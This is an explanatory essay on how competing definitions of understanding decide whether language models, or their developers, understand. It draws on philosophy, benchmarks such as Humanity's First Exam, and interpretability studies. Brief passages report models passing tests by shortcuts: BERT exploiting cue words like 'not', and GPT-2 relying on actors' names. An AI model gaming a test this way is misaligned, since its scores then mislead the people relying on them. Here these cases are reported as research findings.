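# How the definition of understanding decides whether AI systems, or the experts who build them, understand

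## What is asked when we ask whether something understands

To understand something is to grasp how it works or how its parts fit together, not merely to know facts about it. Two arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the word. A doctor who has seen a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose may conclude that "the model does not understand medicine". An engineer at the company that built the chatbot may admit that "nobody understands the model". The doctor is talking about what the program can do with diseases and drugs, while the engineer is talking about how well people can explain the program, so one claim could be true and the other false.

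In both sentences "the model" is probably a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run the network on many examples, measure how far each output is from the right one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way on text. Its basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word in a passage, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains. According to *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), LLMs have billions to trillions of weights and are trained on large stretches of the web plus whole collections of books. Developers then usually train the network further so that it answers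 questions and carries out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) increasingly attributes recent progress to this later training and to extra computation during use. Because the weights come from training, an engineer can write every line of the training code and still not know how the trained network reaches its answers.

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish claims about understanding by giving each the form "S understands T", where S is a system, T is a target, and "understands" stands for some relation between them. Whether S understands T may change if the system, the target or the relation changes.

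The question must specify which system is meant. A claim about LLMs as a class is much stronger than a claim about one trained model with fixed weights. A trained model can also come with tools. If a drug reached the market last month, a bare model whose training ended in the spring has no information about it, while the same model with web search may list its side effects correctly. We then have to decide whether to credit the model alone or the model and the search engine together. Chen and colleagues allow for "distributed" systems, such as a chatbot plus the person who writes its prompts, in which the understanding need not reside in any single part. The same distinctions apply to people. A student may be able to follow a logic problem only with pencil and paper, and a scientific community may understand a subject that no member understands in full. So "nobody understands the model" could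 mean that no individual engineer understands it, or that the entire field doesn't, which is a much stronger claim.

The target, meaning the thing to be understood, varies just as much. Understanding English can mean knowing what words mean or knowing the rules of sentence structure. If a model writes flawless English about a stone dropped from a tower but gets the distance wrong, it has some claim to understand English and much less to understand the physics of falling bodies. When we ask whether an expert understands a model, the target may be the training code, the model's behaviour on ordinary requests, or the steps that led to one answer.

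People specify the relation least often. A 2022 survey asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. The system and target were fairly clear, but each respondent had to decide what "nontrivial" meant. The even split may therefore come from different expectations about machines, different definitions, or both.

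### How things hang together

Philosophers argued about what understanding is long before chatbots, mostly by contrasting it with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that knowledge can be easy to acquire and can come in single pieces. I can look out of the window and know that it is raining, with no idea why. Understanding usually takes more work, and what we understand tends to have parts, as quantum mechanics and the American Civil War do. Even to understand a spilled coffee, we have to connect it to the knee that jolted the table. This is why understanding is often described as seeing "how things hang together". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* adds the familiar example of a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook but understands very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who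 understands a lot but knows hardly anything.

Philosophers dispute how deep the contrast goes. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand something is just to know a correct explanation of it, so theories of explanation and knowledge are together enough to account for understanding. Bradford Skow offers the counterexample of a person who knows that the litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because she has no idea how acid does that. Stephen Grimm thinks that requiring people to know the mechanism is too strict, since it would rule out most everyday understanding. Someone chopping onions can understand why her eyes are watering even if she can't say what onions do to eyes. Philosophers therefore disagree about how much understanding requires even when no machine is involved.

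A more exact test comes from the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. A textbook derivation gives the strength of the field as

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r the distance from the wire, and ε₀ a constant of nature. The formula gives the field as it is, and it also shows what the field depends on. Double the charge and the field doubles; move twice as far away and it halves. The same law, applied again, yields the field of a wire bent into a circle, or of a charged sphere. And some things turn out to make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

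Some regularities fail this test. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but turning the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. Woodward therefore counts only the changes that would follow from an intervention, which is roughly a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. He offered this as an account of explanation, but others have since used it to explain the metaphor of "seeing" connections: a person who understands a system can anticipate whether and how changing one part will affect the rest. A mechanic does this with an engine that is new to her. The test also applies to both of the opening claims. One can ask a medical chatbot what the right dose would be if the patient's kidneys were failing, and ask an engineer what the chatbot would have answered if its training data had not included a certain textbook.

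Understanding also comes in degrees, more clearly than knowledge does. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a child who explains that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit. In a classroom, that counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. In an undergraduate astrophysics seminar it would not, because the standard is higher, and a student who does well in the seminar may still fall short before a panel of experts. Khalifa places such standards on a spectrum that runs from minimal understanding, through everyday understanding and that of a typical scientist, to ideal understanding as its limit. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023) also treats understanding as a matter of degree, from a superficial grasp to a full one.

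Understanding *more* can itself mean several things. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person who is committed to a theory understands its subject to the degree that she can use the theory, that the theory fits the facts, and that she is justified in relying on it. Someone may do well on one of these and badly on another, as when an experienced practitioner makes excellent use of a theory that fits the facts poorly. We also have to decide how much is enough to say outright that somebody understands, so two people could agree exactly on how much a model grasps of medicine and still disagree on whether to say it understands.

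A theory may not have to be true to give us understanding. Physicists use frictionless planes and economists use perfectly rational agents, though neither exists. Linda Zagzebski's example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the rule that an object falling in a vacuum gains 32 feet per second of speed every second. The rule is strictly false because it ignores the pull of everything except the Earth. Zagzebski thinks that for most purposes it gives us more understanding than the truth would, since the truth is too complicated for us to handle. Catherine Elgin goes further and holds that a person can understand something even when some of their central beliefs about it are false. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, though humans and the other great apes actually share an ancestor. Copernicus's theory was a great advance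 on Ptolemy's, even though it wrongly had the Earth moving in a circle.

Duncan Pritchard replies that a competent scientist who works with an idealised law treats it as a useful fiction and does not believe it. If she took it for fact, we would think less of her understanding. Michael Strevens defends the link with truth differently, arguing that an idealisation sets to zero the factors that make no difference to what we want to explain, and so shows correctly which factors do. The extreme positions both look bad. If truth did not matter at all, a coherent delusion would count as understanding, and a student could never find out from her exam results that she had not understood the course. If every belief had to be true, one small error would disqualify the leading expert in a field. Most of the argument is therefore about how central a falsehood can be and whether the person has to recognise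 it as false. Pritchard's condition is hard to apply to a program because, as Chen and colleagues note, it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs.

### A table and a formula

The law of falling bodies also supplies Chen and colleagues with their main example. Two imaginary programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The one they call LOOK-UP contains a table of measured falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time, and g the acceleration that gravity produces, about 9.8 metres per second per second near the ground. For a fall of three seconds the sum is

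d = ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 44.1 metres.

The formula ignores air resistance. Suppose drag slows the ball in the test so that it falls only 42 metres in three seconds. If the table has an entry for three seconds, LOOK-UP correctly returns 42, while EQUATION incorrectly returns 44.1. Across the whole test in this example, LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who see the same results but disagree about which program understands falling bodies better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it has the higher score, and Dr Benchmark considers the score at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time, a relationship that LOOK-UP's table contains only implicitly, scattered over its entries. LOOK-UP is one of several philosophers' inventions that produce good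 answers by suspect means. Others include John Searle's man who answers Chinese messages from a rulebook and Ned Block's conversation machine that runs on stored replies.

Woodward's test favours Dr Decode's choice. For a fall of 3.5 seconds, LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table has no such entry, while EQUATION gives 60 metres, which is slightly too much in air but close. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, EQUATION with the new value gives roughly 7 metres for three seconds. The Moon has no air, so ignoring air resistance introduces no error. LOOK-UP's table cannot account for a change in gravity. Dr Benchmark can still reply that the 83% came from too narrow a test, add new times and other planets, and choose whichever program performs better. EQUATION would then win on her view too, but because it gives more right answers, whereas Dr Decode favours it because of how it gets them.

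So the two disagree about the role of the score. For Dr Benchmark, performing well enough is understanding, while for Dr Decode it is only evidence of understanding, as a high exam mark is evidence that a student has followed the course. Such evidence can mislead, as it did with BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test in which it had to pick the statement that fitted a short argument. Researchers then noticed, as Mitchell and Krakauer recount, that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

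That result does not settle the matter in Dr Decode's favour. A defender of Dr Benchmark can agree that the original score was misleading, because it was a poor sign of the general ability to follow arguments, and still hold that understanding consists in that ability. So nearly everyone has to separate understanding from the evidence for it, though they disagree about what counts as each.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, say that a system understands a domain if and only if it has an internal model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress the data. Compressing data means describing it more briefly, as when one formula replaces a long table. Nobody can observe such a model directly, so we rely on signs: concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, sensible answers to what-if questions,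 and errors that have a pattern. The pattern can show what a formula leaves out. In air, for example, EQUATION always gives values that are too high, and the error grows with the length of the fall, as one would expect from a formula without air resistance. Queloz and Beckmann consider all these signs fallible and trust them mainly in humans, who would find it hard to show all of them without the internal model.

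An engineering project can also settle the question by stipulating a definition. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) defines "understands" by five measurable tests. A machine understands a statement to the degree that it can check the statement against what it already holds, connect its terms to known things, derive consequences and record the steps, carry out the computations the terms call for, and report the limits of what it covers. Under this definition, passing the tests is all there is to understanding, so everyone on the project knows what to measure. But the definition doesn't answer a critic who meant something else by the word.

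People judge whether something understands by its history and experience as well as its performance and inner workings. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who argue over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal states that correspond to key features of anxiety. Another cites the system's excellent test results. A third looks at what the system was in contact with while it learned, and the fourth asks whether it feels anything. Each scientist's evidence might settle the question under one definition of understanding and be irrelevant under another. The first scientist relies on an inner-structure account, which defines understanding as having the right internal representations or procedures. The second relies on an ability account, which defines it by what the system can do. History and experience are usually added as extra requirements to one of these accounts.

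### A ladder of standards

Possible standards for understanding range from lenient to demanding. Almost anything meets the most lenient ones. Eliza, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, would pass a test that required only a fitting reply to some message. The order higher up is rough because, unlike in Wei's formal system, meeting a stronger standard does not guarantee meeting every weaker one. A patient may know exactly what a migraine feels like and still do badly in a medical examination. The last standards for the machine are best read as additions to the earlier ones. The table covers the machine's understanding of medicine and the expert's understanding of the machine.

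| Standard | The model understands medicine if | The expert understands the model if |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | it gives a fitting answer to some medical question | she wrote or ran the training code |
| Familiar cases | it does well on questions like those in its training text | she knows from experience how it usually responds |
| New and altered cases | it is right about unfamiliar patients, and about what would follow if a symptom or a drug were different | she can predict how its answers would change with a new prompt, other training data or altered weights |
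| Inner structure | it reaches its answers through states and steps that match how diseases and drugs work | she can describe the procedure inside the network that produces the answers |
| Suitable history | those states or abilities came from the right kind of contact with illness and patients | her account came from studying this model and its training, and is not a lucky guess |
| Most demanding | it also has conscious experience, for instance of pain | she can explain every output |

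## Understanding as the ability to perform

On an ability account, a pupil understands long division if she can do it. What happens in her head matters only because it lets her do this.

The best-known argument for judging machines this way was about thinking rather than understanding. Alan Turing opened a 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it in the next paragraph. According to Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, he did so because he expected any attempt to define "machine" and "think" to lead to endless philosophical debate. Turing replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. If the judge can't tell which is which, we should treat the machine as thinking.

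The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued a year earlier that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, yet we credit them with thought because of what they say and do. Konigsberg objects that we have much more evidence about people. When someone says she is in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system and that she learned what pain is as a child by having it. This objection is a good one about pain but is weaker about understanding, since a teacher can mark an algebra paper without knowing anything about the pupil's nerves.

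Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use leads to a similar view of language. Chen and colleagues explain that others have extended it to the claim that someone understands the word "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts. If a man vividly pictured a bottle whenever he heard the word, but handed you a shoe when you asked for a bottle, we would say that he doesn't understand the word. Chen and colleagues give a parallel case from physics, in which someone's brain turns out to encode Newton's law of gravitation although she regularly misapplies it. We tend to judge understanding by performance when inner content and performance conflict, and that is probably the best argument for the ability account.

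In 2016 the philosopher Alison Hills set out the abilities needed to understand *why* something is so. Suppose a car won't start because its headlights stayed on all night and drained the battery. Someone who understands this can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the lights being on all night that the car probably won't start, and she can give the right reason when told that it won't. She can also do both for similar cases, such as a torch left on in a drawer. Hills describes this as having the relationship between cause and effect "under your control". Hills also requires a correct belief about the cause, so anyone who applies her account to machines must either decide that machines have beliefs or drop that condition.

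### From one right answer to new cases

If an ability account requires only one right answer, a lucky guess in a multiple-choice exam counts as understanding. A stricter account also requires right answers to variants of the same question. Ananya describes an experiment that tested this, from the time of GPT-4, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues asked six LLMs whether one sentence implied another. For instance, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face". They kept the items that a model got right and reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions.

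A stricter standard also requires the steps to be correct. Nouha Dziri's team had GPT-4 and two of its predecessors multiply numbers and checked each stage of the working. The models were perfect with one- and two-digit numbers and almost always wrong with four- and five-digit ones. Some of the correct products came with incorrect intermediate steps, so a model could pass a test graded on the product but fail one graded on the working.

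The most demanding tests change the rules of the task. In one, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base ten and then in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The answer in base ten is 89. In base nine, 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 does the same, so the answer is 100. According to Ananya, GPT-4 did far better on the ordinary sums than on the altered ones. A person who knew why we carry at ten would adjust quickly.

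These models are old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. But the tests show why two people who both hold an ability account can still disagree about a machine. They may also disagree about how far its success extends. If a program predicts falls in a vacuum well, one person may credit it with understanding falling objects in general, and the other with understanding only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues regard this step from observed performance to a general ability as a major challenge for the account. Performance can both overstate and understate an ability. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that a model can succeed because the test questions were in its training data, and that it can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

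### Block's table of conversations

The standard counterexample to the ability account is a machine that has the relevant ability but apparently understands nothing. Ned Block described it in 1981, after first amending the definition he meant to attack. Turing's test depends on a judge, and a gullible judge might pass a very simple program, while a sharp one might fail an intelligent machine with an odd style. Block therefore dropped the judge and required sensible replies instead. Because intelligent people sometimes keep quiet or play the fool, he required only the capacity to reply sensibly. The amended definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

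Block then imagined that programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine stores the whole list. When you type a remark, it finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next reply. When you answer, it finds one that begins with all three messages, and so on for an hour. The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do even though only one of them is intelligent.

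*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. The argument might be that if the programmers finished the list of replies last year, the machine could not say who won this morning's election, and it would give the same answer whether or not the building was on fire. But a defender of Block can add a news feed and a smoke detector and lengthen the list, so the argument probably only postpones the problem.

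The size of the list is a more obvious difficulty. LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or nearly 10⁹⁴. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table of all these strings would have to fit a hundred trillion entries onto each atom. Most of the strings are gibberish, of course, and Block's list contains only sensible conversations. But suppose that only ten tokens make sense at each position. An hour's conversation might run to 5,000 tokens, which still gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ conversations. The largest LLMs have trillions of weights, or somewhere above 10¹².

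A real machine that converses well on any subject therefore can't be working from Block's list. It has to produce its replies from something vastly shorter, which is possible only if it exploits regularities in language and in what people talk about. Millière and Buckner add direct evidence that LLMs are not literally Block's machine. LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. So very broad success is good evidence that a system isn't just looking things up, while narrow success is much weaker evidence. For example, MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a table of the answers would fit on any phone.

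The calculation doesn't defend the definition against Block's argument, which was about what intelligence *is*. For that purpose a merely possible machine is enough, however big it would have to be. A supporter of the ability account could add that the machine must fit into a reasonable amount of storage, but that is a condition on what is inside the machine, and the account was supposed to avoid such conditions. She could also insist that the machine would understand if anyone could build it. The calculation also doesn't show which regularities a real model exploits. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic who grants that LLMs go beyond memorised text, but thinks that they succeed mostly on cases similar to their training examples and do not generalise reliably beyond them. We can test that claim by seeing whether models can use what they can state.

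### Right definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first ask why exams work on people. A person who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. Since people misunderstand concepts in only a few such ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out.

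An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a *human* can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is *f\**. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\** elsewhere. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

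The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The failure rates were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for both producing and editing. The models got about 28% of the judging questions wrong, but guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the failure rate is doubled to make pure guessing equal 1.

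Another test checked whether a model contradicted itself by having it produce an example or non-example of a concept and later classify its own text. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 still had a failure rate of 0.52 on editing, which tied for the worst.

It is unclear whether the failures are as inhuman as the name suggests. Mancoridis and colleagues compared the models with people only by using examples that a person who understood the concept would not get wrong. They did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Students often recite definitions they can't apply, as the researchers partly concede with the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula. To address this, they added several correct classifications to the keystone, and the models' success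 on further questions rose only modestly. All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

Even if we accept every number, the result counts only against the lenient version of the ability account, in which a good definition is enough. The study itself defines understanding by what a system gets right, but it requires *f* to agree with *f\** on every case, so a poet who misjudged one borderline haiku would fail.

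### Once or every time

A Google DeepMind benchmark shows how much the verdict on current models depends on the scoring. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and another asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

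The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

The generous and the strict rule can give very different results for the same model. Suppose that it answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each try and that its errors are independent. Over four tries,

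chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

chance of four right answers = *p*⁴

With *p* = 0.97, the first is practically 1 and the second is about 0.89. If a family required sixteen right answers in a row, the chance would fall to about 0.61. Real errors may well cluster on particular questions, in which case the chance would fall less steeply.

Each rule goes with a different meaning of "can". Someone who has holed one long putt can, in a sense, hole long putts, but we wouldn't bet on the next one. Under the generous rule, a model understands if it can sometimes produce the right answer. Under the strict rule, it understands only if it does so every time it is asked. Neither rule is wrong, but they suit different uses. A person who can pick the best of four drafts needs only one good one, while an automated process with many steps needs every step to work. If each step succeeds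 97% of the time, the process is more likely than not to fail by the twenty-third step. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, makes the same point about AI agents that act without supervision.

The exam is also biased towards failure by design. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. By an ability standard, experts who understood these models well could predict which easy questions the models would get wrong. The researchers instead started with failures that people had posted on social media, then tried new questions to see which ones the models got wrong.

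People are not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which 70 people answered simple questions about everyday situations, such as where Chicago is if Ali faces it and then turns right. The researchers later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong, and the second answers matched the first only moderately well. If understanding required giving the same right answer every time, many people would not count as understanding things we normally say they understand.

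Most of the models' remaining mistakes involve pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Trick questions in plain text no longer separate people from models as well. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 such questions, once reported that nine people, who averaged 83.7%, had beaten every model, including one that scored 81.9%. Its makers have since crossed that statement out.

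### Understanding as freedom from exploitable contradictions

Understanding can also be defined as consistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes that a model understands a set of words to the extent that nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against its answers. The idea goes back to the "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "the Nile is longer than the Danube" and 0.5 to "the Nile is not longer than the Danube", and these are its prices for tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true. A trader sells the model half a ticket on each statement and collects 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Exactly one of the statements is true, so she pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10 whichever river is longer.

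The definition has two parameters. The number *k* limits how many statements the trader may combine in one bet, and ε is the largest guaranteed profit, per unit staked, that we are willing to overlook. A model understands to degree (*k*, ε) if

Inc*ₖ*(*q*) ≤ ε

where *q* stands for the model's probabilities and Inc*ₖ* for the best guaranteed profit from bets on at most *k* statements. At *k* = 2 the trader can exploit a statement and its negation, or two phrasings of the same question. At *k* = 3 she can also exploit a model that puts A above B and B above C but doubts that A is above C. A higher *k* and a lower ε make the standard more demanding. Requiring perfect consistency over everything would be hopeless in practice, because the general problem of checking it is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. So on this view understanding always comes in degrees.

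Dragonevskiy measured four small open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The models were nearly consistent within one question format, but across two formats a trader could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.15 against the smallest and 0.064 against the largest. The largest was almost perfectly consistent about which city is the capital of which country, but had a median loss of 0.43 on which of two mountains is higher. By the definition, it understands "capital of" but not "higher than".

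There is reason to expect such gaps in a model trained to predict text. If half the authors in the training data assert something and half deny it, and each side has its own style, a perfect predictor should give different answers to the same question in the two styles. Dragonevskiy proves that a larger model or more data won't remove this inconsistency, since the model is doing what the training rewards. But with an added penalty for the trader's profits, the median loss on negations in the main experiment was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after ordinary training, and accuracy on facts did not fall.

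Consistency is too lenient as a full definition of understanding, because a perfectly consistent believer in a flat Earth would meet it, and so would a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5. Dragonevskiy acknowledges both cases and says that consistency is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Consistency makes more sense as one item on a list like Hills's, alongside being right.

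### Proofs that nobody had written

The evidence of machine ability that is hardest for a sceptic to dismiss comes from mathematics. Kelly and colleagues begin their paper with two results from 2026. The first is AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This progress is formally verified, meaning a computer has checked every step of the argument. The second is a reported formalisation in Lean 4, a programming language for such checking, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a long-open conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

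Memorisation can't explain a new proof. The model's training data may have included many of the ideas it used, just as a mathematician would have seen many of them before, but combining them to make progress on an open question is the kind of transfer to new cases that the stricter tests were designed to detect. A formal proof also avoids the problem with GPT-4's multiplication, where wrong steps could still lead to a right answer, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

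A model that tries thousands of approaches and keeps whatever the checker accepts may owe much of its success to the checker, so it might be fairer to credit the ability to the two together, along with any mathematicians who guided the work. A theorem needs only one correct proof, so mathematical discovery is scored by whether any attempt succeeds, however many fail. Beyond producing a proof, Hills would expect someone who understands why a theorem is true to be able to explain it in her own words and say which parts of the argument would carry over to a similar problem. Mathematicians can test these further abilities by asking.

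A supporter of the ability account still has little reason to deny that the best current models understand a good deal of mathematics. A model that miscounts coffee mugs has failed at something other than mathematics, much as a great mathematician might have poor eyesight. If understanding also requires being right every time, the same models do not yet fully understand how to read a neon sign.

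## Understanding as the right inner structure

In 2025 researchers trained GPT-2, a small early LLM, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, which it did reliably. When they looked inside the model, they found that it was relying on actors' names, because some appeared mostly in good reviews and others mostly in bad ones. Replacing one name with another often reversed the classification. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses this case to show that a model can get good results by using a shortcut.

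An ability account also gives grounds to fault this model, which fails once the names change, but someone has to think of changing them. On an inner-structure account, the model didn't understand the reviews even while its score was high, because it got its answers in the wrong way.

The practical argument for looking inside a model is about untested cases. Suppose a chatbot scores 95% on a test of diagnosis, and a doctor consults it about a patient who puzzles her. She would like to know how well it has done with similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only something that persists in the model from one case to the next can justify relying on it for a new one. They add that she will need the concept of understanding to ask about this, whatever word she uses. Chen and colleagues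 likewise think that looking inside a model can justify inferring a general ability from a finite set of test results.

We would be looking for a procedure. The vision scientist David Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system covers three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) applies these levels to LLMs. Developers choose the training task and know the hardware. They also know every multiplication the program performs, but nobody can tell from a list of multiplications whether the program is calculating a sum or retrieving a stored answer.

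Keller and Eisenmann reject the common sceptical argument that a program trained only to predict the next word can contain nothing but word statistics. They think it misunderstands optimisation. Training rewards correct predictions but leaves open which procedure produces them, so finding out whether a given model has found a good procedure requires examining that model.

### Three things to find

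In their earlier paper on LLMs, Beckmann and Queloz start from the old idea that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and say what a model must have inside it for each.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing, and it requires a feature. At each stage of processing, a network's state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is usually a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the corresponding thing. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and pictures, and its strongest responses were only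 to that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This showed that the feature affects the model's output, which its response to mentions of the bridge could not establish alone.

Features are hard to find because a network has far more of them than it has neurons, the units whose values make up the list. They fit because their directions overlap slightly, so a single neuron contributes to many features. To separate them, researchers train a second network to rewrite the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero at any moment. If this works, each entry stands for one recognisable thing.

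*State-of-the-world understanding* requires the right connections between features. In a model that has learned that Michael Jordan played basketball, the feature for Jordan activates the feature for basketball through the model's weights. To track facts that change while it is running, the model also needs an internal record that changes with them.

*Principled understanding* requires a circuit that carries out a general procedure, so that the model can handle cases it has not stored. A very simple circuit that completes repeated names shows how a few parts can carry out a procedure. Suppose a text mentions "Michael Jordan" and later repeats "Michael". One part of the network has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael", and a later part looks for a word with that mark and copies it. The circuit works equally well on random strings, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count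 it as principled understanding, because it doesn't capture any rule that ties facts together.

### A board game and a street map

The best-known evidence for a changing internal record comes from Othello, a board game in which each player traps lines of the opponent's discs and flips them. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns a square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on such lists, without giving it a board or the rules, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. It did so even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had excluded from the training data, which removed a quarter of all possible games.

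To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li's team used probes. A probe is a small program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. The simplest type computes

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the list of internal numbers, **w** a direction and *b* a constant, and a positive score means "yes". These simple probes did badly at telling black squares from white ones. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%.

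A sceptic could reply that a clever enough probe finds things the system itself doesn't use. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable program could pick them out of its calculations, and nobody would say the model understands them. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered part of this objection by using probes to test whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. With this change, simple probes read the whole board almost perfectly.

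The interventions were better evidence. Both teams altered the model's internal record of a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which showed that the record existed and that the model used it.

Probes can still mislead. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that stand for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares lay next to each other, which could suggest that the model represents the board's layout. But Li's team had seen a weaker version of this pattern with probes trained on randomly scrambled versions of the moves, so probing itself may create some of the pattern. The model also seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when cruder rules may be enough.

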